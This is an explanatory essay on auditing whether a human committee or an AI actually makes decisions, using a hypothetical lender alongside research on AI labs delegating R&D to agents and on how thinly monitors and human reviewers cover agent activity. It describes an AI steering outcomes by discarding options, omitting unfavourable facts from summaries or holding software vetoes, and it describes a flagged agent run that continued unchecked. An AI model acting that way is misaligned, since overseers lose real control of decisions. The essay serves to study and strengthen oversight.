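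Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adds a comparison with baseline accuracy. Wrong AI advice reduced the professionals' accuracy to well below that baseline, so they would have done better to ignore it. The problem may not be specific to machines, though. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by humans and labelled some of it as an AI's. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. The lender could test for this by planting a few flaws in reports from a human analyst.

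Other groups have resisted bad advice much better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 3.9 per cent of US Army cadets at West Point and 9.0 per cent of members of the public followed incorrect AI advice. In a trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5 per cent of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that supervising doctors identified most of these errors, and that doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. The hallucinations were not planted, many were mild, and the 6.5 per cent excludes any that the cardiologists missed.

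The nearest evidence for programming is Anthropic's test of Claude Code, in which paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. Because results vary this much between tasks, the lender cannot use another profession's catch rate and has to measure its own.

The design of the screen may explain some of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort is consistent with the low override rate at the Polish job centres.

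### Rarity, suspicion and trust

Rarity alone cannot explain the 50-point gap. People often miss rare problems because they have stopped expecting them. If the AI is right on 98.5 per cent of applications, the committee meets a natural mistake about once every three weeks, and it is normal for a member to relax after 60 sound recommendations. But the matched files without advice were just as rare as the flawed recommendations, and members got 80 per cent of those files right. The test also made flaws about four times as common as usual, so the committee may catch an even smaller share in an ordinary year.

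Planting flaws may also change the habit the auditor is trying to measure. GAO lists this as a benefit of the airport system, which helps screeners stay attentive and recognise things they seldom see. The auditor should compare the catch rate in the first ten weeks with the rate in the last ten. If the rate rose, the average would understate how well the committee now reviews the files and overstate how well it did before.

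Members who suspect a test will read more carefully, so a high catch rate is less convincing than a low one, and the committee's 30 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low. The auditor can ask members to report suspected tests, as Houston did, and recalculate the rate without those files. If members had recognised 5 of the 12 flaws they caught as tests, the rate on the remaining files would be 7 out of 35, or 20 per cent.

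The objection that planted flaws deceive colleagues is harder to answer, because the test depends on deception. The lender can limit the harm by telling members that it will plant flaws during the year, without saying when or how many, and by explaining each one after the test. Hundl and colleagues consider support from staff and managers essential to Houston's programme. Members may still start to distrust sound advice. If overrides of ordinary recommendations rose from 3 to 6 per cent, the committee would reject 30 more a year, although the AI makes only about 15 mistakes. The auditor should therefore track the override rate and pause the test if it rises.

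Missing a flaw that nobody could have seen is evidence of inability, and it would be unfair to treat it as deference. If the members had got only 12 of the 40 matched files right without advice, their 12 catches with it would not be a sign of deference. The lender would still lack a working safeguard, but it would need better training or tools rather than more attention from the members. When TSA's testers recorded why a screener had failed, they had to choose between a lack of knowledge, skill or care, and GAO found that some chose one cause by default after ruling out the other two. The unaided files give the lender firmer evidence because they show what the same people can do without advice.

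Even that evidence is incomplete if the members have relied on the AI for years, since their unaided judgment may have weakened. The auditor can check by giving the same 40 files to experienced lenders who have never worked with the system. If those lenders get 38 right, the members' score of 32 may partly reflect judgment weakened by following the AI.

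## Checking who controls the questions, options and reviews

The planted flaws tested how the credit committee handles the recommendations it receives. But an AI can decide the outcome earlier, by controlling which applications the members see, which terms they can choose from, or which facts the summary mentions. It can also decide the outcome later, if no loan goes out without its clearance. Zheng and colleagues make this point about research teams, where a participant with no right of approval can shape a decision by controlling which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others see. An agreement rate doesn't measure this kind of authority, because people can reject every recommendation and still be choosing among options the AI selected.

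### The option nobody saw

Suppose the lender also has its AI draft the terms of business loans. A bakery asks for £60,000, and the AI works out four possible answers:

- lend £30,000 now and £30,000 in six months if sales hold up;
- lend £30,000 and no more;
- lend £60,000 secured on the owner's home;
- decline.

If the members saw all four, they would prefer them in that order. But the AI filters out loans with more than one payment, so it discards the staged loan, shows the members the other three options and recommends the one secured on the owner's home. The members read the whole file, reject the recommendation and lend £30,000. The log shows that an attentive committee overrode the AI. Yet the bakery gets half the money it wanted because the AI removed the option the committee would have chosen. Asking the members for an initial judgment would not help if they chose from the same three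 options.

If there are n options and the AI shows m of them, it can lead the committee to choose any of its top n − m + 1, but no lower-ranked option, by listing that option with others the members like less. For the bakery, 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the AI could get the committee to choose either the staged loan or the £30,000 loan. With ten options and three on the list, it could get any of the committee's top eight chosen. To do this deliberately, the AI would have to predict the members' preferences, and the members would have to accept the list as complete, but a crude filter can have the same effect by accident.

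An AI that discards options has not necessarily taken over the decision, because someone has to shorten a long list. The committee loses the decision only when it would have chosen an option that the AI discarded. To test for this, the auditor has the software log every option the AI considers. On each of 40 loans, the auditor then picks one discarded option at random and returns it to the list unmarked. If the committee chose the restored option on 10 of the 40 loans, the AI would be removing an option the committee preferred in about a quarter of cases, with a 95 per cent interval of about 14 to 40 per cent. The true share could be higher, because the AI may have discarded several options and the auditor restores only one.

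The log cannot contain options that the AI never generated, so for a few loans, an experienced lender should write a list of options from the file alone, before anyone opens the AI's list. Letting the members ask the AI for more options is a weaker safeguard, because they have no reason to ask when they already have three sensible ones.

### Applications that never arrive

Some lenders let software turn away hopeless cases before a committee meets. If a lender receives 1,250 applications a year and its AI declines 250 of them, the committee has no influence over a fifth of the applicants, however carefully it decides the other 1,000.

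To check the filter, the auditor draws 50 of the 250 at random and mixes them into the committee's ordinary files without the AI's verdict. If the committee approves 10 of them, the filter is turning away about 50 people a year the committee would have lent to, with a 95 per cent interval of about 28 to 83. Even if the committee approves none, the filter could be turning away as many as 15 such people a year. The auditor must draw the sample because, if the AI drew it, the system being checked would in effect be selecting the evidence.

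An AI that only sorts the queue has a milder form of the same power. If it puts awkward applications at the end of the week's 20, the members reach them when they have the least time. Shuffling the order in randomly chosen weeks would show whether an application's position affects its result.

### What the summary leaves out

Members who accept a recommendation in 40 seconds have time to read the AI's summary but not the file. The summary can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true, so the auditor has to check it for omissions as well as errors.

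Two lenders from outside the committee can read 50 files and list the facts that matter under the lending policy, noting whether each supports or counts against the AI's recommendation. They then check which of these facts the summaries mention. Suppose they find the following.

| Facts in the 50 files | Total | Left out of the summaries | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the recommendation | 300 | 60 | 20% |
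| Count against it | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The summaries are two and a half times as likely to omit a fact that counts against the AI's recommendation as one that supports it. They omit more supporting facts in total, so a simple count would suggest the opposite slant. Some slant towards the recommendation is natural, because a writer who has reached a conclusion tends to explain it, but the members need the opposing facts most.

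The auditor can test whether the slant changes any votes by replacing the AI's summary with a human-written one on a random half of the files and hiding the recommendation on all of them. Any difference in decisions between the two halves would then come from the summaries.

### Vetoes in the software

The directors who reportedly would not invest without VITAL's corroboration had at least agreed on that rule, but software can give an AI a veto that nobody discussed. For example, a payment system might block the release of money until an AI's fraud check comes back clear, even though the lending policy doesn't include that condition.

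To find out how hard it is to overrule the AI, the auditor should put a dummy loan through the system with the committee's approval and an objection from the AI, because the written policy will not reveal this. If the money can go out only after two managers enter passwords and wait three days, the committee can overrule the AI in theory but will seldom bother. If, according to the loan records, the AI objected to 300 loans and none went ahead, the AI probably has a veto in practice, although it might have been right each time. The auditor can tell which by checking whether any of the 300 files contained a good reason to lend.

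Zheng and colleagues treat authority as specific to each action, which is useful for finding such controls. The power to propose something differs from the power to approve, redirect or stop it, and an AI "critic" that finds a problem may have no authority to halt the work. For each step in a loan, the auditor can record who performs it, who can approve it and who can stop it. If only software can stop or release a loan at some step, the auditor should send the dummy application there.

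### When one AI reviews another

An organisation with more AI output than its staff can read may ask a second AI to check it and pass on only the doubtful cases. The second AI then decides what the humans review. Companies that develop AI have gone furthest with this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which its engineers had missed. Whether the reviewer has a veto depends on how easily an engineer can merge a change over its objection.

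Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "Handoff" to mean AI companies delegating their research and development to AI agents. They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. This is helpful because companies have delegated the three at very different speeds.

Execution has shifted to AI more than any other part of the work, though the figures here don't show who chose what to build. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure of over 90 per cent for November. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked 5.7 workdays for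 every human workday.

### What it means for an AI to "lead"

The Apollo report cites Anthropic's August 2026 figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Pistillo and colleagues take the figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. Campbell (2026) also reported the figure for the technology site Engadget on 17 September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

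Here "leads" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while humans supervise, correct the course and approve the output. At the level below, "collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, and humans make the choices and put the pieces together. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research is at the "collaborates" level or higher, but the company reports no measured area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

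So the 26 per cent does not mean that Claude makes a quarter of Anthropic's decisions. The Apollo report's summary treats the figure as a sign that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. The body of the report, which is more cautious and closer to the evidence, describes decision-making as the least advanced part of Handoff and says that humans still control the most consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

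The figure is still a reason to worry about who holds real authority. A person who only sets a task at the start and approves the result at the end leaves everything in between to the agent. A week-long research task involves many more choices of method than the four through which the agent influenced the specialists in Anthropic's trial.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues also report that humans review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity. Neither company published that figure, which Apollo worked out from their separate disclosures. OpenAI's imply that it escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' sessions for human review. Anthropic reports that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50. The calculation is:

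transcripts per week = 100,000 / 0.002 to 100,000 / 0.001 = 50 to 100 million

share that people read = 50 / 100 million to 50 / 50 million = 0.00005 to 0.0001 per cent

The result covers only dedicated safety reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It doesn't count the engineers who check an agent's work as part of their jobs, so people may still look at work that gets no safety review. Those checks don't amount to safety reviews, because an engineer who wants a piece of code to work may not notice that the agent also did something else.

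People read only 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, after automated filtering and AI-written summaries have narrowed the selection. Software therefore decides which flagged transcripts people see, and Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

Random sampling would help, but it could still miss many serious flags. If reviewers spent 10 of their 50 weekly readings on flags chosen at random, they would read 520 in a year. Finding nothing serious in any of them would suggest that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of flags are serious, but that could still mean almost 600 of the 100,000 flags each week. Planting flaws throughout the agents' work is a better way to test whether the whole system catches rare problems, which is why Pistillo and colleagues propose it. They would measure the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and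 the people miss.

It would also help to publish the result for each stage. Suppose monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws, the filter passes 40 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 30. The system misses 70 per cent of the flaws, mainly because of the filter, which drops 40, while the monitors miss 20 and the reviewers miss 10.

Their other measure of review is the time from an agent's action to a human's remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. During that time, the agent could act without anyone's permission. A large incident could take much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would probably speed up in an emergency.

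### What humans still decide

The companies say that people still set the direction of research and make the major decisions. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that people supply the goals, even when Claude works out the method, and that Claude remains much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees have the power to approve or stop the most consequential steps.

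In a project from April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had taken about a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The project is mixed evidence about who held authority, because choosing the problem and the scoring rules gave the humans a lot of power but was also their only meaningful contribution.

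Anthropic has also tested Claude on smaller choices of direction, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human's choice had turned out badly, the result does not show that Claude has better judgment overall. But it suggests that researchers will have more reason to accept Claude's suggestions about what to do next, which in Aghion and Tirole's model leads a principal to investigate less.

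Outside evidence broadly supports the companies. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, it concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, mainly because AI was helping researchers. It did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

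There is also a commercial reason to expect the human role to shrink. Anthropic has found that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, an infinitely fast AI would save at most 20 minutes, while halving the wait would save 40. As the AI gets faster, waiting for a person to approve its work takes up a larger share of the session.

### Measures of direction and authorization

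Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately on who sets the direction of research and who authorizes its major steps. The last column of the table lists what each measure could miss.

| Measure | What the company would report | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automation level | A score from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy) for each type of task, and any line of research where AI leads every task | Choices that agents make inside tasks led by humans |
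| Resources | Computing power that agents can spend without approval, and their access to training runs and tests | Cheap experiments with large consequences |
| Reserved decisions | The decisions that only humans may make, such as starting a large training run | Who drafts the options for those decisions |
| Human judgment | The share of planted flawed proposals that humans override | Good proposals that agents never put forward |
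| Failed limits | Every case where an AI made a reserved decision anyway | Cases that nobody noticed |

Reporting on each line of research matters because an average can hide lines that AI leads entirely. Suppose there are ten lines of research with ten equal tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The company would report 26 per cent whether AI led two or three tasks in every line, with people closely involved in all of them, or all ten tasks in two lines and six elsewhere. In the second case, no human would lead any part of those two lines.

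The list of reserved decisions is the easiest measure to adopt, but companies have been vague about it. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", but didn't specify which. A list would give an auditor a defined class of decisions to check, which the lender's working test requires. But an agent that prepares the only three launch plans a safety committee sees has the same power as the AI that discarded the bakery's staged loan. Companies should therefore record who proposed the options for each reserved decision, and have someone outside the project draft an alternative for a sample of those decisions.

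In March 2026, other researchers proposed a separate set of metrics, including capital's share of spending on AI research, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work. Spending is easier to audit than judgment because it appears in a company's accounts, but it is only an indirect sign of who decides, since capital's share could rise because chips became more expensive. Researchers' time is more informative. If they used to spend half the week designing experiments and now spend it approving agents' designs, the options now come from the agents, even though a human still authorizes every one. Neither figure can show whether researchers think about what they approve, so a company would need the planted proposals as well.

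### When the baseline moves

The experiments on the lender's committee use its unaided decisions as a baseline, but years of working with the AI may already have shaped those decisions.

In the lender's trial, the advice appeared to raise the committee's agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points, from 85 to 97 per cent. Suppose the same members would have agreed with the AI only 75 per cent of the time before the lender bought it. The AI's full effect on agreement would then be 22 points, and 10 of those would look like the committee's independent judgment.

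The auditor can check whether the committee's decisions have moved towards the AI's by running the AI on applications that the committee decided before the system arrived. If the provider trained the AI on those decisions, it will match them for that reason, and the auditor will need other files. Even a real change may be harmless, because the members may have learned something true from the AI. A panel that has never used the AI can judge whether the members' decisions got better or only became more like the AI's.

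Lost skill distorts the planted-flaw test in a similar way, because the test measures its 50-point gap from the 80 per cent of files that members now get right without advice. If they once got 95 per cent right without advice, the AI has lowered their accuracy on such files by 65 points, but the test detects only 50.

Doctors who regularly use AI may become worse at working without it. A 2025 study at four Polish endoscopy centres compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But if AI use contributed to it, a hospital that first tested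 the AI after doctors had grown used to it would overestimate the benefit, because the doctors' unaided skill would already have declined.

Judgment can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times without the participants knowing. The average rating of the human-written idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. The reliability of the repeated ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency.

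That inconsistency limits what an auditor can conclude about one person. The standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points, so the smallest change that clearly exceeds the noise is:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A researcher who rated an idea 4 in March and 8 in April might not have changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues could not trace the changes to AI, and the relative importance that participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed stable. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI changes people's standards, but it shows why an auditor needs a fixed point of comparison. Zhang and colleagues had used the first round of ratings to tune the system that selected the AI's ideas for the second. The new selection seemed better until they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's rating.

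The lender can use this method by giving the committee the same set of closed files every year, with new names and no advice, and comparing the decisions across the whole set instead of single votes. It works best if the first round takes place before the lender starts using the AI.

Asking people whether they have changed is much less reliable. "Who's in Charge?", a 2026 paper, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships. In some cases Claude wrote an entire personal message and the user appeared to send it unchanged. The paper measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and private chats differ from a committee's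 work. But users rated the conversations with this potential higher than others, so a lender should not expect its committee members to complain when the AI starts to replace their judgment.

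## Reaching a finding and acting on it

The lender's auditor must now use the records and experiments to reach a finding about a stated class of decisions over a stated period. Under the lender's written test, the AI is the real decision maker only if the evidence meets every requirement, so the auditor also needs a finding for cases where the evidence meets some requirements but not others.

| Finding | Effect of opposite advice | Response to flawed advice |
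|---|---|---|
| The humans decide | Changes fewer than half of the decisions | The committee rejects at least half |
| Shared: the humans have a working veto | Changes at least half | The committee rejects at least half |
| Shared: the AI controls the facts | Changes fewer than half | The committee follows more than half |
| The AI decides | Changes at least half | The committee follows more than half |

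A committee and an AI can share a decision in two ways. The committee might defer to the AI on matters of judgment but overrule it when the file shows it is wrong. Or the committee might have firm views about risk but accept whatever income figure the AI supplies. To find that the AI decides, the auditor must also show that the same majority follows it as a settled practice, and that the members could have caught more of the flaws without its advice.

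### The lender's committee

The weaker measures all have innocent explanations, which the auditor can check against the other evidence. Independent agreement with the AI can't fully explain the 97 per cent agreement rate, because members' first votes matched the AI on only 85 per cent of applications. It is also unlikely that members read the applications carefully somewhere else before their 40-second approvals, because they caught only 30 per cent of the planted flaws. The 80 per cent switch rate may partly reflect sensible deference to a better adviser, but at least some of that deference is misplaced, because the same members got 80 per cent of the matched files right without advice.

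The auditor should find that the AI decided the difficult applications, because the evidence on them passes all three of the lender's thresholds. The same three members voted with the AI at least 92 per cent of the time in every quarter, opposite advice changed the decision on an estimated 60 per cent of borderline files, and the committee followed 70 per cent of the flawed recommendations.

That finding describes the class as a whole, not each loan in it. If 60 per cent of the 200 difficult decisions depended on the advice, the AI settled about 120 of them and the committee settled the rest, but nobody can tell a particular applicant whether the AI or the committee decided their case.

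The finding has two weak points. First, the interval for the 60-point effect starts at 44, below the lender's mark of half. If the auditor had no view beforehand, the probability that the true share is at least half is about 90 per cent. That would meet a civil court's standard of more likely than not, but not a 95 per cent standard, so the lender should choose the standard of proof when it chooses the marks. Second, the experiments took place after the year the finding covers. Final agreement in the first-vote trial was again 97 per cent, which suggests that the committee's habits had not changed, but that inference would fail if the members had changed.

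In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases.

The evidence on the 800 routine applications is much weaker. The committee matched the AI on 784 of them, but a competent committee and a good AI would agree on nearly all of these, and the auditor never tested opposite advice on them. The planted flaws help somewhat, because those files had right answers and the committee accepted even 8 of the 15 easy flaws. But the auditor chose files that had something wrong in them, and most routine files don't. The auditor should make no finding about who decides routine applications, and should warn the lender not to rely on the committee to catch the AI's mistakes on them.

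Changing two of the numbers changes the finding on difficult applications.

| Case | Effect of opposite advice | Planted flaws caught | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60 points | 12 of 40 | The AI decides |
| One number changed | 60 points | 30 of 40 | Shared: the committee has a working veto |
| Both changed | 20 points | 30 of 40 | The committee decides |

The effect would be 20 points if the committee approved 32 of the 50 files with advice to approve and 22 of the 50 with advice to refuse. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 1 to 39 points, entirely below 50. The agreement rate, the approval time and the switch rate are the same in all three rows, but in the last row the innocent explanations become the likely ones. Members who catch 75 per cent of flaws, almost as many as they catch unaided, must be reading the files at some point, and they probably have good reasons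 when they switch.

### Why no override rate can be the threshold

The right override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a fixed threshold would misjudge some committees, though it would be much easier to apply. Suppose a committee counts as the real decision maker if it overrides the AI in at least 5 per cent of cases. If the AI were right 98.5 per cent of the time, a committee that made no errors would override it in only 1.5 per cent of cases and fail the test. A committee that missed two thirds of the AI's mistakes would pass if the AI were right only 85 per cent of the time.

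Even with a single AI, the override rate does not show whether a person's judgment is good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges in a large American city with the algorithm that advised them. It compares how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the same share of people. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done, including nearly 70 per cent who did no better than random choice, while the other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances.

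A high override rate can also accompany good decisions. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge went against the recommendations in just over 30 per cent of cases and still classified defendants more accurately than the algorithm alone. In a field experiment on loans, by contrast, too much disagreement made decisions worse. One of the researchers said that evaluators added value mainly when they overrode the algorithm because it seemed to contradict itself (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

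*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate, and it lists several rival definitions of excessive reliance. Two are accepting advice more often than the system is right and accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. The lender's committee accepts 97 per cent of ordinary recommendations and 70 per cent of flawed ones, so if the AI is right 98.5 per cent of the time, the committee's reliance is not excessive by either definition. Yet the committee let through 20 planted flaws that it was capable of spotting.

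### Two errors and the burden of proof

The auditor may wrongly condemn justified reliance. Members who hear that they defer too much may start to override good advice, and people are often bad at choosing what to override. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a mistake. At that ratio, encouraging more overrides would add about two mistakes for each one it corrected.

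The opposite error is to clear a committee that overrides the AI only in trivial cases. A committee that rejected the AI's advice on 60 small, routine loans but followed it on all 200 difficult ones would have twice the override rate of the lender's committee, even though it left every difficult decision to the AI. Separate results for difficult applications, like the lender's, would show this.

The burden of proof should depend on which error would do more harm. If the lender tells applicants or a regulator that people make its decisions, it should have to prove it. Like Uber, the lender holds the records, and only the lender can run the experiments. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the common claim that a human "in the loop" automatically assures oversight. Under a burden of proof, organisations that make this claim would have to support it with evidence. They can do so because they can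 measure oversight, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues. Under this rule, the lender could not present its committee as a safeguard on routine applications, because the evidence there is inconclusive.

Anyone who accuses a committee member of having stopped exercising judgment should have to prove it, as the claimant had to in Smithton. Evidence that is enough to change the lender's procedures may therefore be too weak to discipline anyone.

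The people who run the tests should have no stake in the result. That rules out the committee and its managers, who might also reveal the tests. The AI's provider has to supply version histories and a way to hide or alter recommendations, but it should not choose the files or mark the answers, because it wants to keep the customer. An internal auditor who reports to the board rather than the head of lending can run a first inquiry. If the lender plans to show the result to a regulator or a court, an outside auditor should repeat part of the work.

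### Restoring the committee's judgment

If the lender wants the committee to decide, the most direct remedy is to make members record a view before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people used an AI with either simple explanations or one of three forcing designs. Forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and it helped people who enjoy mental effort the most. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people reject more correct advice, so there was no significant net gain.

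Newer results are just as mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them what the plan assumed reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Asking how the result would change if one step were different worked less well, although participants found that question more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking only the first. A lender using this approach should ask one pointed question, such as what the recommendation assumes about the applicant's income, and should not judge the question by how helpful reviewers find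 it.

Relying on first views can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a panel of outside lenders found that the AI was right in 18 of the 24 files where the committee switched. Holding the members to their first votes would have prevented 6 mistakes and caused 18, a net increase of 12 in 200 applications.

A tie-breaker may reduce that problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The paper applied the rule to more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it was more accurate in every dataset. It needed a second person in 22 to 49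 per cent of cases.

The lender should expect a smaller gain. When the AI disagreed with the people in those datasets and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the tie-breakers sided with it 71 per cent of the time. The lender's committee already gives way in 80 per cent of disagreements, so it has much less correct advice left to adopt. The rule also did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because independent people often made the same mistake as the AI. The lender would gain independence with little extra work. The committee's first votes differ from the AI on 15 per cent of applications, so a tie-breaker would see about three a week. The rule does give the AI one of up to three votes, but that vote is visible to everyone.

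Members also need time to form a view. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists' estimates shifted more towards the AI's when the pathologists were short of time. If the committee handled only the difficult applications, about four a week, each member's weekly reading would fall from 6 hours and 40 minutes to 80 minutes.

Withholding advice on a random share of applications also helps members keep skills that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues people lose by overseeing a system. But hiding the advice does not simply return people to how they worked before. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The table shows their results on diagnoses where the AI was usually wrong.

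| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% |
| The AI's wrong predictions | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had deferred to them | 55% | 42% |

Hiding bad advice recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, though the remaining gap of seven points could be due to chance. The clinicians still missed treatments, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The AI in that study withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong, so a missing prediction did carry information. If the lender picks files at random and tells the members so, they have less reason to infer anything from a missing recommendation.

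More explanation is the easiest remedy for software companies to supply, but the evidence for it is poor. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with reasons for each. Overall accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, but participants caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, 35.4 per cent compared with 43.8 per cent. Accuracy rose because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, so a lender that measured only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that oversight had improved.

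Explanations did help in the loan experiment that ASU News describes, where seeing the algorithm's main reasons made it easier to notice when they conflicted. They may have helped there because a contradiction gives the reviewer something to check. Another option is to have people answer part of the question without seeing the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the AI's two best answers adopted its suggestion 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Participants who worked on separate parts of the problem, without the AI's answers, showed no such pattern. One committee member could work out each applicant's income from the documents before anyone opens the recommendation.

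### Narrowing the AI's role

The lender could instead stop the AI from making recommendations in the cases it wants people to decide. HIIG describes a traffic-light system, common in credit checks, in which green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow cases go to human analysts. For this lender, the AI would recommend results on routine applications but only check the documents on difficult ones. It could point out, for example, that a payslip contradicts a bank statement, but it wouldn't suggest what to do about it.

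This division assumes that people are better at the hard cases, which is doubtful. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) ran a randomised experiment in car lending. Human and automated underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse as the loans became riskier and more complex. Overall, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults.

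It makes more sense to give people the cases where they know something the AI does not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) examined loan officers at a small-business lender who decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations. They added more to profits when they gathered soft information, which does not fit on a form, and less when they were tired or disliked algorithms. *Second Opinions* found that human checks at LendingClub, an American online lender, predicted defaults that the AI's score had missed. A committee that sees only the same short credit history as the AI has little to add, even if the case is difficult.

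### Delegating openly

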